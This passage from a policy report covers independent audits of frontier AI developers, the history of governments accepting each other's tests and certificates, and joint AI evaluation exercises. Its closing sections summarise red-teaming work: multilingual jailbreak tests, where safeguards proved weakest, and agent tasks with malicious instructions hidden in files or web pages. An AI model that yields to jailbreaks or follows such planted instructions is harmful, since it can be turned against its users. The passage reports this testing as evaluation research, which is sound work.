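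These projects are narrower than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks OpenAI's claim that the pilot satisfies the accord is plausible, but finds that the pilot does not meet Altman's pledge. If the pilot does satisfy the accord, the accord's third layer requires rather little, because an evaluator could fulfil it by examining one type of risk for six weeks.

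Under the accord, the outside auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board. None of the four layers entitles any government, American or foreign, to the report. Publication depends on what each evaluator has negotiated. Apollo Research obtained the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this as an essential part of the pilot. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has reserved the right to redact security-sensitive, privileged or proprietary material, but not to remove a finding because it is unfavourable. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards, quoted by Krywko, expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

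### Auditors who want rules for auditors

Some audit firms have complained that the accord sets no rules for them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord calls for independent assessments without saying who may conduct them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai would require minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent quality reviews.

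Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary associated with the audit firm A-LIGN, makes a similar case. It adds that a credible market protects careful auditors from competitors who undercut them.

Both firms would gain from such rules. Schellman sells the accredited assurance that Desai recommends, as the article discloses, and its client Anthropic is one of the accord's signatories. If governments required accreditation, firms like Schellman would already qualify, while METR or Apollo Research might have to spend months getting accredited in a field that has no requirements yet. The complaint is still correct, because the accord's wording would allow a developer to hire a firm that had helped design its controls, which ISO/IEC 17021-1 would forbid for a management-system certificate.

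The administration doesn't seem eager to fill the gap. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) quotes a White House official who thinks the leading companies should reach a consensus on what they want. Some officials and AI executives also consider the existing evaluators too close to the companies, so even a government that wanted to appoint auditors would have trouble agreeing on a list.

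### Grading the audit

A short review of one model and a long investigation of a whole company can both be called an independent audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to tell them apart. The levels measure how much confidence an audit justifies, so an unsafe company could in principle undergo a high-level audit and do badly.

At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly comment on a particular system. Level 1 is the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI. At level 2, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and assess risk across the organisation. The paper calls for the most advanced developers to reach this level soon. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but levels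 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

A foreign regulator could use such a grade immediately, even without accepting the auditor's conclusion. If a developer publishes a favourable report graded at level 1, the regulator knows that the auditor mostly took the company's information as given, and can ask for more. Without a grade, the regulator has to work this out from the details of the audit, if the company publishes them.

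Under the proposal, auditors would also state the assumptions their conclusions depend on, and the conclusions would lapse automatically if those assumptions stopped holding, for instance after a major change to the model. This would suit frontier AI better than a three-year certificate, but a country that had admitted a model based on an audit would need to hear quickly when the audit lapsed.

Someone has to check that an auditor who claims level 2 has done the work. Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal to inspect the auditors of listed companies. They also recommend standard terms of engagement, to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors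 and developers. Several of Brundage's co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which stand to receive more access and work if governments adopt these ideas. As with Schellman, this interest is a reason to examine the proposal closely, but it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

An honest audit protects nobody if the company ignores it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a study from Harvard's Belfer Center published on 18 November 2026, looked for public evidence of what companies did with outside evaluators' findings.

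The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, and extracted 1,120 findings about frontier models. They classified 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate.

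The study counted a response only if the company had described a specific measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. A developer that quietly fixed the problem would therefore look the same as one that did nothing. The 86% is better read as the share of serious findings for which outsiders can't tell whether anyone acted. Similarly, Wang and colleagues could confirm only about half of what companies had promised the White House in 2023.

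Governments did not make up for the companies' silence. The study documented some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 findings, and binding action in only one case. In Gujarat, by contrast, an adverse report went to a regulator that could shut the plant.

Reports from embedded evaluators may get better results than the average report in the study, since the evaluators work alongside the people who could fix a problem and the accord makes a board committee responsible for following it up. But a foreign government would not see the company's response unless the company disclosed it. The easiest remedy is probably for the company to publish a reply to each serious finding, stating what it changed or why it changed nothing.

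### What a foreign regulator would need

A regulator first needs to know what the auditor was able to see, because it cannot judge the audit otherwise. Before the accord, METR examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. It could draw on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to indicate where its conclusions depend on such evidence, but a reader abroad cannot check those conclusions. The regulator would need either the confidential version or the chance to question the auditor in private, along with a list of anything the auditor had requested and been refused.

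Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors primarily need access to people, since a million documents can be as useless as none. Staff who can speak safely to outsiders also provide a check on the audit. Brundage, in *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, argues that when whistleblowers are strongly protected, a lack of reports is stronger evidence that the company hasn't flagrantly broken its rules, because someone would probably have come forward if it had.

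Independence is harder to establish in such a small field. METR says that it takes no funding from frontier developers, and it announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Refusing developers' money removes the incentive that corrupted the audits in Gujarat, but an evaluator funded by donations still needs the developer's permission to return. Personal ties are common too. Curi reports that a lead outside investigator of an OpenAI incident is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR responded that he joined after the investigation had ended. Embedded auditors who share an office and a social life with the developer's staff may also find it hard to criticise them. Disclosure and cooling-off periods would help, as would a second evaluator from another country who has no reason to expect a job at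 the company.

A regulator could assess an auditor's competence against ISO/IEC 17025, the accreditation standard for testing laboratories. It requires a laboratory to validate its methods and estimate the uncertainty of its measurements, which is difficult for tests as new as those of frontier models. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, and few organisations other than developers could assemble one. An auditor with deep access must also be able to keep secrets. In 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents at METR itself, including one in which attackers stole a key for using public models. It believes they obtained no sensitive information, but an evaluator that holds a developer's confidential records will attract more capable attackers.

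Liability gives an auditor a financial reason to be careful. After the PIP breast implant scandal, the EU Court of Justice left it to national law whether patients could claim damages from a notified body. German courts rejected a patient's claim against TÜV Rheinland, while the Paris Court of Appeal held in 2021 that the company had been negligent. A victim's chance of compensation depended on where they sued, even though the same EU directive applied in both countries. With AI audits, a foreign victim would usually have no contract with the auditor, and a small non-profit auditor could not pay for a catastrophe. Compulsory insurance would help with moderate losses, but for larger ones the threat of losing the right to audit is probably a better deterrent than a lawsuit.

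A foreign regulator could inspect the auditors itself. The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects foreign firms that audit companies listed in the United States. In 2022 it gained access to firms in mainland China and Hong Kong after Congress threatened to ban trading in the shares of companies whose auditors the board could not inspect. A regulator could accept AI audits only from firms that register with it and let it examine their working papers. The EU might have a large enough market to insist on this, but most countries would have to rely on another country's inspections.

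## When have governments accepted each other's tests and certificates?

Governments have often accepted foreign test data, less often foreign certificates, and very rarely foreign decisions. They have usually kept some way to refuse a product they consider dangerous. Governments that came to rely heavily on each other had generally spent years checking each other's work first.

In *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation*, Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans (2016) counted more than 130 signed agreements between governments to accept each other's tests and certificates. Typically, a laboratory in the exporting country tests a product against the importing country's rules, and the importing country accepts the result without changing those rules. Only EU members, and Australia and New Zealand under their own arrangement, go further and accept each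 other's rules, so shops in one country can sell most goods that are legal in another.

Nicolaidis and Shaffer (2005) point out in *Transnational Mutual Recognition Regimes* that recognition always comes with conditions. A government can insist on assessing the other country's system first. It can keep some checks on each product, such as the final approval, or limit which products the agreement covers. It can also monitor how the other side performs and withdraw if it loses confidence. These conditions can partly replace one another. For example, two governments with little experience of each other might start with a few low-risk products and add more later.

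### Chemicals: shared data, separate decisions

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, set up its Mutual Acceptance of Data system in 1981. If a laboratory in one participating country tests a chemical using the OECD's test guidelines and principles of good laboratory practice, the other participating countries must accept the data. All 38 OECD members and seven other countries take part, according to the OECD's *Testing of chemicals*.

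The guidelines specify the method for each test, so a regulator who reads a result knows what the laboratory did. To measure short-term toxicity in fish, for example, a laboratory exposes groups of fish to several concentrations of the chemical for 96 hours, counts the deaths and calculates the concentration that kills half the fish.

Good laboratory practice is meant to ensure that a laboratory actually ran the test it reports. In the 1970s, American officials discovered that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, a large contractor that tested chemicals and drugs for manufacturers, had fabricated some of its results. Under the OECD principles, a laboratory writes a plan before the study begins, names a director responsible for it, keeps the raw data, and has staff outside the study check the work. A national authority inspects the laboratories in each country, and inspectors from other countries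 periodically evaluate that authority. A regulator in Korea can therefore use a study from a Dutch laboratory it has never visited.

The system obliges countries to accept a study's data, but each country still decides how dangerous a chemical is and whether to allow it. For instance, the EU took the weedkiller atrazine off its market in the 2000s, while the United States continued to let farmers use it. A country can also require a type of test that others don't.

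The savings appear to be large. OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019) estimates net savings of more than €309 million a year. APEC's *OECD Mutual Acceptance of Data for Chemicals*, a summary by the Asia-Pacific trade forum, lists savings of €317.9 million and costs of €8.8 million, or about €36 saved for every euro spent. It also reports that laboratories need 32,702 fewer animals a year to test new industrial chemicals.

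The estimate covers the OECD's whole environment, health and safety programme, although on its website the OECD attributes all of the savings to the data system. The programme also produces common formats for documents and computer methods that replace some tests. The figures come largely from surveys of governments and the chemical industry. Both groups benefit from the programme, and they had to estimate how many tests they would otherwise have repeated. An earlier report, based on data from 2006 to 2008, estimated €177 million. Even if the true figure is half the later estimate, the system saves many times what it costs.

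The most useful feature of the OECD's chemicals system for frontier AI is that it separates data from decisions. Governments that disagree about how much biological risk to tolerate could still use the same test results. But unlike AI models, chemicals stay the same, so the OECD can spend several years on a guideline, and a good study remains useful for decades.

### IT security: a certificate that lost two levels

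The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products such as firewalls and smart cards. A licensed laboratory examines the product, and a national certification body, usually part of a government security agency, reviews the work and issues the certificate. Evaluations have seven assurance levels. At level 1 the laboratory checks mainly that the product works as described. At higher levels it studies more of the design and makes more serious attempts to break in. The level therefore shows how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product, much like the AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose. A level 4 product is not necessarily more secure than a level 2 product.

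Members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement recognise each other's certificates, although the arrangement states that it has no binding effect in national or international law. Before a country's certificates count abroad, experts from other members watch its certification body at work on real products, and they return for periodic reviews. A country can also join to accept certificates without issuing any. Common Criteria's *News and Events* reports that Cyprus did so in August 2025.

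The arrangement of May 2000 covered certificates up to level 4. Its replacement, ratified on 8 September 2014, generally covers them only up to level 2, plus a check on how the maker fixes faults after sale. *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, from the German cyber security authority BSI, lists one main exception, for products evaluated against a "collaborative protection profile". Such a profile sets out the security functions a type of product must have and how laboratories should test them.

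Members had several reasons for the cut. A firewall maker could write its own list of security claims, so two level 4 certificates could cover very different things. (An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has the same weakness, since each company sets its own risk criteria.) At the higher levels, the result also depended on the skill and persistence of the testers trying to break in, which no certificate could show. And evaluations took so long that a maker might have replaced the product by the time the certificate arrived. The United States pressed for detailed profiles instead, arguing that a narrower test that every laboratory performed the same way would be worth more than a deeper one that laboratories performed differently.

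Where members have agreed on a profile, recognition can still include elements up to level 4. But profiles take constant work. In late 2025, the group responsible for disk encryption published changes to individual test steps and asked for comments by 8 December. Makers, laboratories and government agencies take part in such groups, so the people who know the products best help write the tests.

Fewer members accept each other's certificates at higher levels. Most other members recognise a German level 5 certificate only up to level 2. A smaller group of European states kept recognising certificates up to level 4, and higher ones for smart cards and similar hardware, for which their laboratories share knowledge of attacks and agree on how to rate them. The EU has since written a Common Criteria scheme into binding law, which has applied since February 2025. Governments rely on their own approvals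 for their most sensitive systems, and the worldwide arrangement allows a member to refuse a certificate on national security grounds.

This case is closer to frontier AI than chemical testing is, because laboratories that test a model's safeguards also try to defeat them. About thirty governments, most of them on good terms, found that they could not rely on each other's laboratories for the hardest part of such testing unless they had agreed on the details of the attack.

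### The 1998 agreement between the EU and the United States

The most ambitious attempt by governments to recognise each other's certificates, a binding agreement between the EU and the United States, mostly failed. The two signed it in 1998 after four years of negotiations. American and European chief executives had lobbied for it jointly, and some estimates of the savings exceeded $1.5 billion. Each side kept its own rules, but its laboratories would test products against the other's requirements, so that exporters could have their products tested once, at home.

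The agreement had six annexes, one for each sector. The table draws on Correia de Brito and colleagues for the first five and on the European Medicines Agency for the last.

| Sector | What happened | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Telecoms equipment | In operation since December 2000 | The industry increasingly used international standards, and the US regulator had begun to allow private laboratories |
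| Electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with each other) | In operation since December 2000 | As for telecoms |
| Recreational boats | In operation from June 2000 to 2006 | The EU added noise and emission rules that the annex did not cover |
| Electrical safety | Never started | The US regulator insisted on checking European laboratories itself |
| Medical devices | Defunct by 2003 | The two sides classified and controlled risks differently |
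| Drug-factory inspections | In operation since November 2017 | The US regulator needed to assess every national inspectorate |

By 2016, only the two annexes on telecoms and electromagnetic compatibility were working, and they covered about a fifth of the trade the negotiators had expected.

Electrical safety is the clearest failure. The EU lets makers of electrical goods such as kettles declare for themselves that they comply with its rules, so American exporters already had easy access to Europe. European exporters were the ones who stood to gain, because the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires a laboratory it has approved to certify electrical equipment used at work. American manufacturers saw little reason to help, and the laboratories OSHA had already approved would have faced new competitors.

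European governments nominated their laboratories, mostly in applications not written in English. OSHA rejected several as incomplete, insisted on visiting the laboratories, and began charging for the visits in October 2000. The annex said that OSHA "shall rely on" the European authorities for those visits, so the EU thought the Americans had broken the agreement. OSHA thought the EU had approved the applications without much review. Both complaints seem justified, because the treaty required OSHA to rely on European officials without giving it a reason to believe they had done their job.

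Nicolaidis and Shaffer attribute much of the trouble to the division of labour in Washington. Trade officials wanted an agreement, while OSHA and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would have to answer for any dangerous product that got through. Both agencies obstructed the agreement where they thought it compromised their duties. In medical devices, for example, the EU let makers themselves declare that many low-risk products met its requirements, but the FDA wanted to keep control over even those. The two sides extended the three-year trial period by two years and then gave up.

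Even the successful agreements were of limited use to exporters. In 1998 the EU also began letting telecoms equipment makers declare their own compliance, so American exporters soon needed the annex less. Correia de Brito and colleagues conclude that such agreements are feasible mainly in lightly regulated markets, where exporters need them least. Large exporters often already had another way to get certified. American boat makers, for example, could use an American laboratory that subcontracted the certification to a European one, and many had done so for years.

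In 2004 the European Commission decided it was no longer worth negotiating agreements that left both sides' rules unchanged. It preferred to seek recognition where the rules already matched. A separate agreement with the United States that year, on 49 types of ship's equipment, was easy to conclude because both sides applied International Maritime Organization rules.

### Twenty-one years to accept a factory inspection

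The annex on medicines covered good manufacturing practice, meaning how a factory keeps its drugs pure and correctly dosed. If French inspectors had checked a factory in Lyon, the FDA would no longer need to send its own.

*Mutual Recognition Agreement*, a progress report to Congress, explains that the FDA had three years from December 1998 to judge the inspection systems of the EU's 15 member states. The FDA did not finish in that time. The member states shared EU manufacturing rules, but each employed its own inspectors, so the FDA had to study national laws and practices country by country. PharmTech, a trade journal, describes two further obstacles. The two sides disagreed about how to protect companies' confidential information, and in 2004 ten more countries joined the EU, most of them formerly communist states whose authorities the FDA hardly knew.

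Over the following decade, drug production spread across the world, and the FDA did not have enough inspectors to keep up. In 2012, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to rely on foreign inspections. From 2014, FDA experts travelled to Europe to watch EU officials audit each of the 28 national inspectorates. The FDA also reached a confidentiality agreement with every authority and checked how each prevented conflicts of interest, according to *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex*, an FDA official's account (Abdoo, 2019).

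Under the USTR's *United States–European Union Amended Sectoral Annex for Pharmaceutical Good Manufacturing Practices*, the two sides assess each other's drug inspectorates by different tests, "equivalence" for the EU and "capability" for the United States. The American wording probably made agreement easier, because the FDA could approve an inspectorate without endorsing the whole legal system behind it.

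Recognition then came in stages, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026). The FDA recognised France, Italy, Spain and four other current members on 1 November 2017, Germany in June 2019, and Slovakia last, on 11 July 2019. From that day, European importers could also stop retesting batches of human medicines made and tested in the United States.

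By December 2019 the FDA had postponed 157 inspections in the EU after reading European reports. The EU had also carried out 29 inspections at the FDA's request, and the FDA 14 at the EU's. This is a useful but modest result for five years of preparation. The benefit should grow as the agreement expands. The FDA finished assessing the authorities for veterinary medicines in May 2026, and since October 2025 European authorities may rely on FDA inspections in other parts of the world on a case-by-case basis. Human vaccines are still outside the agreement's operational scope. Both sides can inspect a factory in the other's territory at any time.

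Nobody has shown whether these agreements made medicines safer. The US National Academies reviewed such agreements around the world, some of them decades old, and found surprisingly little data on how well they work. Postponing an inspection saves money, but whether it also protects patients depends on how inspectors use the time they save.

### One audit, five regulators

The medical device annex failed, but the FDA later joined the Medical Device Single Audit Program, which has some of the same aims. The program lets a manufacturer have one audit instead of several for Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. An auditing organisation visits the factory and checks its practices against ISO 13485, the management-system standard for medical devices, and against the additional rules of whichever of those countries the company sells in. The regulators in those markets can all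 use the report.

The five regulators run the programme together under their own national laws, without a treaty, and each decides how far to rely on the report. Canada relies on it most, and will not license most devices unless the manufacturer has a certificate from the programme. The FDA accepts the report in place of a routine inspection but still sends inspectors if it suspects a problem. In every country, the national regulator still decides whether to allow a device onto the market.

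The FDA had resisted private auditors under the 1998 agreement, but accepted them in the audit programme, most likely because it has more control over them there. Under the 1998 agreement, European governments chose the European assessors. In the audit programme, the regulators assess the auditing organisations themselves, rather than relying only on an accreditation body's judgement, and accompany some of their audits. Auditors must report serious failings to the regulators within days.

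Manufacturers still choose and pay their auditors, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did. Regulators can read the audit reports, which guards against leniency, though less well than assigning auditors at random. Another rule stops manufacturers from leaving out a country whose requirements they would fail. According to Emergo by UL, a consultancy, a manufacturer that joins to sell in one of the five countries must have the audit cover any of the others where it also sells.

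The programme grew slowly at first. Citeline's *More Manufacturers Sign Up For Single Audits As MDSAP Becomes Operational* reported 158 manufacturing sites when the three-year pilot ended in December 2016. Canada then made the programme compulsory from 2019, which gave many more companies a reason to join. This requirement in one large market was enough to fill the programme, and the other four regulators got the reports without having to require them.

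The American rules became more like the others only after the programme had started. For the programme's first decade, the FDA had its own quality system regulation, and auditors had to check compliance with it as well as with ISO 13485. The American regulation has incorporated ISO 13485 since 2 February 2026, according to *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)* by DNV, one of the auditing organisations. The EU, the United Kingdom and Singapore take part only as observers. EU notified bodies still certify devices, although they may consider the programme's reports when planning their own follow-up audits.

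### Aviation: reliance and its partial reversal

Aviation authorities have come closest to accepting each other's decisions. An airliner needs a type certificate, which confirms that an authority has found the design meets its safety rules. Under an agreement between the EU and the United States, signed in 2008 and in force since May 2011, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American designs and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies European ones. Each then "validates" the other's certificates by issuing its own approval after a shorter review.

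Over the years, the reviews got shorter. The rules were already similar, and the US Government Accountability Office's *Aircraft Certification* (2022) credits the agreement with bringing the two processes closer together. The two authorities also drew up a plan to accept more of each other's approvals "without any further technical review" (EASA, *EU - USA Bilateral Agreement*). On 8 March 2019, officials agreed to cut the fees that American companies paid to EASA, because EASA was duplicating less of the FAA's work (FAA, *Aerospace Pact Lowers Fees on U.S. Companies*, 2019).

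Two days later, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia. Another had crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, and the two accidents killed 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, and Boeing had not fully explained to the FAA what the software could do. Because EASA relied on the FAA's findings, it was partly relying on Boeing's assessment of its own aircraft.

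The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, grounded the Boeing 737 MAX a day before the US regulator, the FAA, did. It then refused to rely on the FAA's judgement about when the aircraft could return to service. The FAA cleared the MAX in November 2020, and EASA followed in January 2021, after its own flight tests and simulator sessions. EASA's director, Patrick Ky, said that the agency "did not rely on others to do this for us" (AIN, *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service*, 2021).

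The change went beyond one aircraft. Ky told the European Parliament that EASA had been reducing its involvement in projects approved by the FAA, and that "we have stopped this trend". According to Infobae's *Europe Pledges Full Scrutiny of US Jets as Max Signoff Nears* (2021), EASA would conduct more of its own reviews, pay more attention to how pilots interact with the aircraft, and treat Canadian and Brazilian designs the same way. Aviation Week's *The Growing Regulatory Divide From The 737 MAX's Return* found early signs that EASA was serious. EASA published a long and specific list of further work on the MAX, while the FAA acknowledged that more work was needed but had not published a list. EASA also raised concerns about Boeing's next large aircraft, the 777X.

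Two members of the US Congress asked whether this violated the agreement. The head of the FAA replied that his agency was "closely monitoring" how EASA handled American projects (AIN's *Dickson* (2021)). Neither side withdrew, and in June 2022 GAO still found the two processes largely similar and reported that both authorities were working to bring them closer together.

More European scrutiny might not have prevented the crashes, since EASA had reviewed the MAX before airlines began to fly it in Europe and had also missed the fault. The crashes showed more clearly that EASA could not tell how much of the certification work the FAA had done itself. A government that accepts another's verdict on a frontier model would also need to know how much of the testing the other government did, since the developer may have run most of it.

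### What the successful cases have in common

Similar rules help, but they need to be similar only in the areas where countries accept each other's findings. Chemical regulators share test methods but disagree about what to ban. The medical device regulators shared one audit for years even though their rules differed, because auditors could check the differences separately. Aviation authorities rely on each other's findings about a whole aircraft, so their standards need to match almost entirely.

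Nicolaidis and Shaffer warn that compatibility between regulatory systems explains success only if researchers measure it independently of the outcome. Otherwise, they can call any two systems that reached an agreement compatible. Europe's medical device rules seemed too different for the FDA in 2003, yet a few years later the FDA was building a joint audit with four countries whose rules also differed from its own. Control over the assessors probably mattered more than how similar the rules were.

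The regulators who will be blamed for failures must trust each other. Chief executives and heads of government supported the 1998 agreement, but OSHA did not trust the European laboratories, and that was enough to stop its annex. The drug annex worked once the FDA wanted it for its own reasons and had sent people to watch the European inspectors at work. This took about five years for 28 inspectorates that already applied common European rules. Such observation is slow, but it may be the only way to learn things that do not appear in the paperwork.

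Recognition has also gone furthest where the test method is stable and different testers get the same result. The fish test meets this condition, but an attempt to break into a firewall does not, at least until somebody writes down the steps. When the Common Criteria members doubted that their high-level evaluations were comparable, they narrowed recognition and focused on common profiles.

All of these arrangements let a country stop relying on the others. Nicolaidis and Shaffer call full withdrawal the "nuclear option", and governments have seldom needed it. EASA took a milder step when it returned to longer reviews but left the agreement in place. A regulator is more likely to start relying on a foreign authority if it can later reduce that reliance slightly without a diplomatic crisis.

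Withdrawing recognition of a certificate helps only if authorities can stop the product from being used. They can ground an aircraft within hours. Nicolaidis and Shaffer cite satellite television as a case where reversal would be impractical, since a government can hardly prevent its citizens from receiving the signal. An openly released AI model would be similar, because users would already have copies by the time anyone found that the certificate was wrong.

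### Which cases had binding law behind them

Three of the five cases rested on binding international instruments: the 1998 agreement, the aviation agreement, and the OECD council decision behind the chemicals system. That decision binds members under the OECD's founding treaty, although no court enforces it. These three cases are mainly evidence about the conditions for trust, and they provide little evidence about whether practices can spread without treaties.

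The Common Criteria arrangement and the medical device programme are better evidence on that question. Both show that governments can use each other's certificates and audits for years without being legally obliged to. But the Common Criteria members recognise only modest levels of assurance unless they have agreed on the tests in detail, and the medical device regulators share an audit of the factory but judge the device themselves. In both cases, domestic rules give the certificate most of its value. For instance, a Canadian medical device licence depends on the audit certificate, and many government purchasers of IT ask for a Common Criteria certificate.

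Binding law was not sufficient either, as the electrical safety case showed, but it does seem to help where an agency is already willing. It can settle questions such as who may see confidential reports, and it makes the arrangement harder for the next government to drop. The table uses the four levels introduced in the kettle example, from sharing a method (level 1) to accepting another authority's decision (level 4).

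| Case | Deepest level reached | What each country keeps | Legal form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemicals (OECD) | 2, test data | The judgement of the risk and the decision to allow or ban | Binding decision of the OECD's council |
| IT security (Common Criteria) | 3, certificate, generally up to assurance level 2 | Purchasing decisions and approvals for national security | Non-binding arrangement |
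| EU-US telecoms equipment and electromagnetic compatibility | 3, certificate of compliance with the importer's rules | Its own rules and market surveillance | Binding agreement |
| EU-US drug-factory inspections | 2, inspection findings | Approval of the medicine and the right to inspect | Binding agreement |
| Medical device audits | 2, audit report (3 in Canada, which requires the certificate) | Approval of the device and inspections for cause | Cooperation between regulators under national laws |
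| EU-US aircraft certification | 3, findings about the design, moving towards 4 until 2019 | Its own type certificate, a review of variable depth and the power to ground aircraft | Binding agreement |

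## Are model evaluations reliable enough for another country to accept?

Simple automated tests are probably reliable enough for another country to accept, provided that the laboratories agree on their settings. There is not yet enough evidence that two countries would get the same result on the tests that matter most for severe risks, such as whether an agent can break into a network or whether a novice can make a pathogen with a model's help.

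As in the OECD's chemicals system, a regulator could rely on foreign results only if different laboratories got nearly the same result from the same test. With an AI model, the test includes not only the questions but also the tester's choices of prompt, how much the model may write, how many attempts it gets and how to mark its answers.

The best evidence comes from three joint testing exercises that members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ran between 2024 and 2025. The Network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, they launched it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it in December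 2025 to reflect a new focus on the science of measurement.

### Three institutes, one model

In the pilot, American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's openly released model. They used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer. The American institute also ran a test in fourteen languages. The table shows the scores that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published.

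| Institute | Maths (% correct) | Reading (F1 score, out of 100) | Prompt for the reading test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore | 96.2 (at first 89.9) | 77.5 | Basic instructions and four examples |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 | Basic instructions, no examples |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 | Detailed instructions to reason step by step, no examples |

The maths test shows how a setting can change a score. All three institutes gave the model eight solved problems and asked it to reason step by step, yet Singapore's first score was 6.5 points below the American one. The teams compared their code and transcripts and found two causes. One was the limit on how much the model could write. A model that reaches the limit before answering scores nothing, even if its reasoning is good. The other was the program that extracts the final answer, which can mark a correct answer wrong if it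 extracts the wrong part of the text.

After the teams aligned these settings, Singapore's error rate fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, so more than half of the original errors had come from the set-up rather than the model. If all three institutes had used Singapore's first settings, they would probably have agreed on a score that was too low, so agreement between institutes does not prove that a result is right.

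On the reading test, the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts. The American team spent more time improving its prompt, and the model scored more than nine points higher with it than with the British team's. Neither score was a mistake, but a government that saw only one would have formed a different impression of the model depending on which it saw.

### Ten languages

The second exercise, published in February 2025, tested the safeguards of Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). Singapore ran the tests, and reviewers in the participating institutes checked the answers in their own languages.

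Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, report that reviewers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English. Resistance to jailbreaks was the weakest area, and in Japanese, Korean and Swahili only about half of the answers from at least one model were acceptable.

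A third model also graded the answers. Its grades differed from the human reviewers' on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and more than 5% in six of the ten languages. In the most common kind of disagreement, the model accepted an answer that began with a warning but then gave harmful information. For example, a user who had a lock of a named person's hair asked whether they could use it for a DNA test. The model accepted the answer because it was factual and contained a warning, but the human reviewer thought the detail encouraged the user to go ahead.

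Acceptable answers can also differ by country. Canadian reviewers marked the Cantonese answers and found that one prompt, meant to get the model to infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, no longer tested for misuse in Canada because the copyright had expired there. A government might therefore accept a foreign laboratory's transcripts on such topics but mark them again under its own law. This is less of a problem for biological tests, since a working recipe for a pathogen is dangerous everywhere.

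The exercise also included cybersecurity tests, for which the institutes agreed on prompts beforehand. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), this saved time they had spent reconciling results in the pilot. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, cites the exercise in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) when discussing how safeguards against weapons and cyberattacks can weaken in other languages.

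### Agents

In July 2025, the Network published a third exercise, this time on agents, which use tools such as a web browser or email to carry out tasks. The full report, Seah, Zheng and colleagues' *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), describes two sets of tests. The United States did not take part, although the cybersecurity tests used its version of one benchmark.

Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which covered two models and nine languages, with 156 tasks in each language. In some tasks, the testers asked the agent directly for something harmful, such as creating a fake identity. In others, they hid a malicious instruction in a file or web page that the agent would read. A third group of tasks was harmless but easy to mishandle, such as posting a set of messages when one contained a password.

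One model passed 46% of the tasks on average, and the other passed 23%. The overall pass rate was slightly higher in English, at about 40%, but one of the models did better in French.

In these figures, an agent failed if it behaved dangerously, but also if it refused a harmless task or could not carry it out. In English, about 30% of harmless tasks failed for technical reasons. In Farsi, the agents often started a harmful task but could not finish it, and the Canadian team that analysed the results expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable in it. To interpret a pass rate, a foreign regulator would need separate figures for harm, refusal and technical failure.

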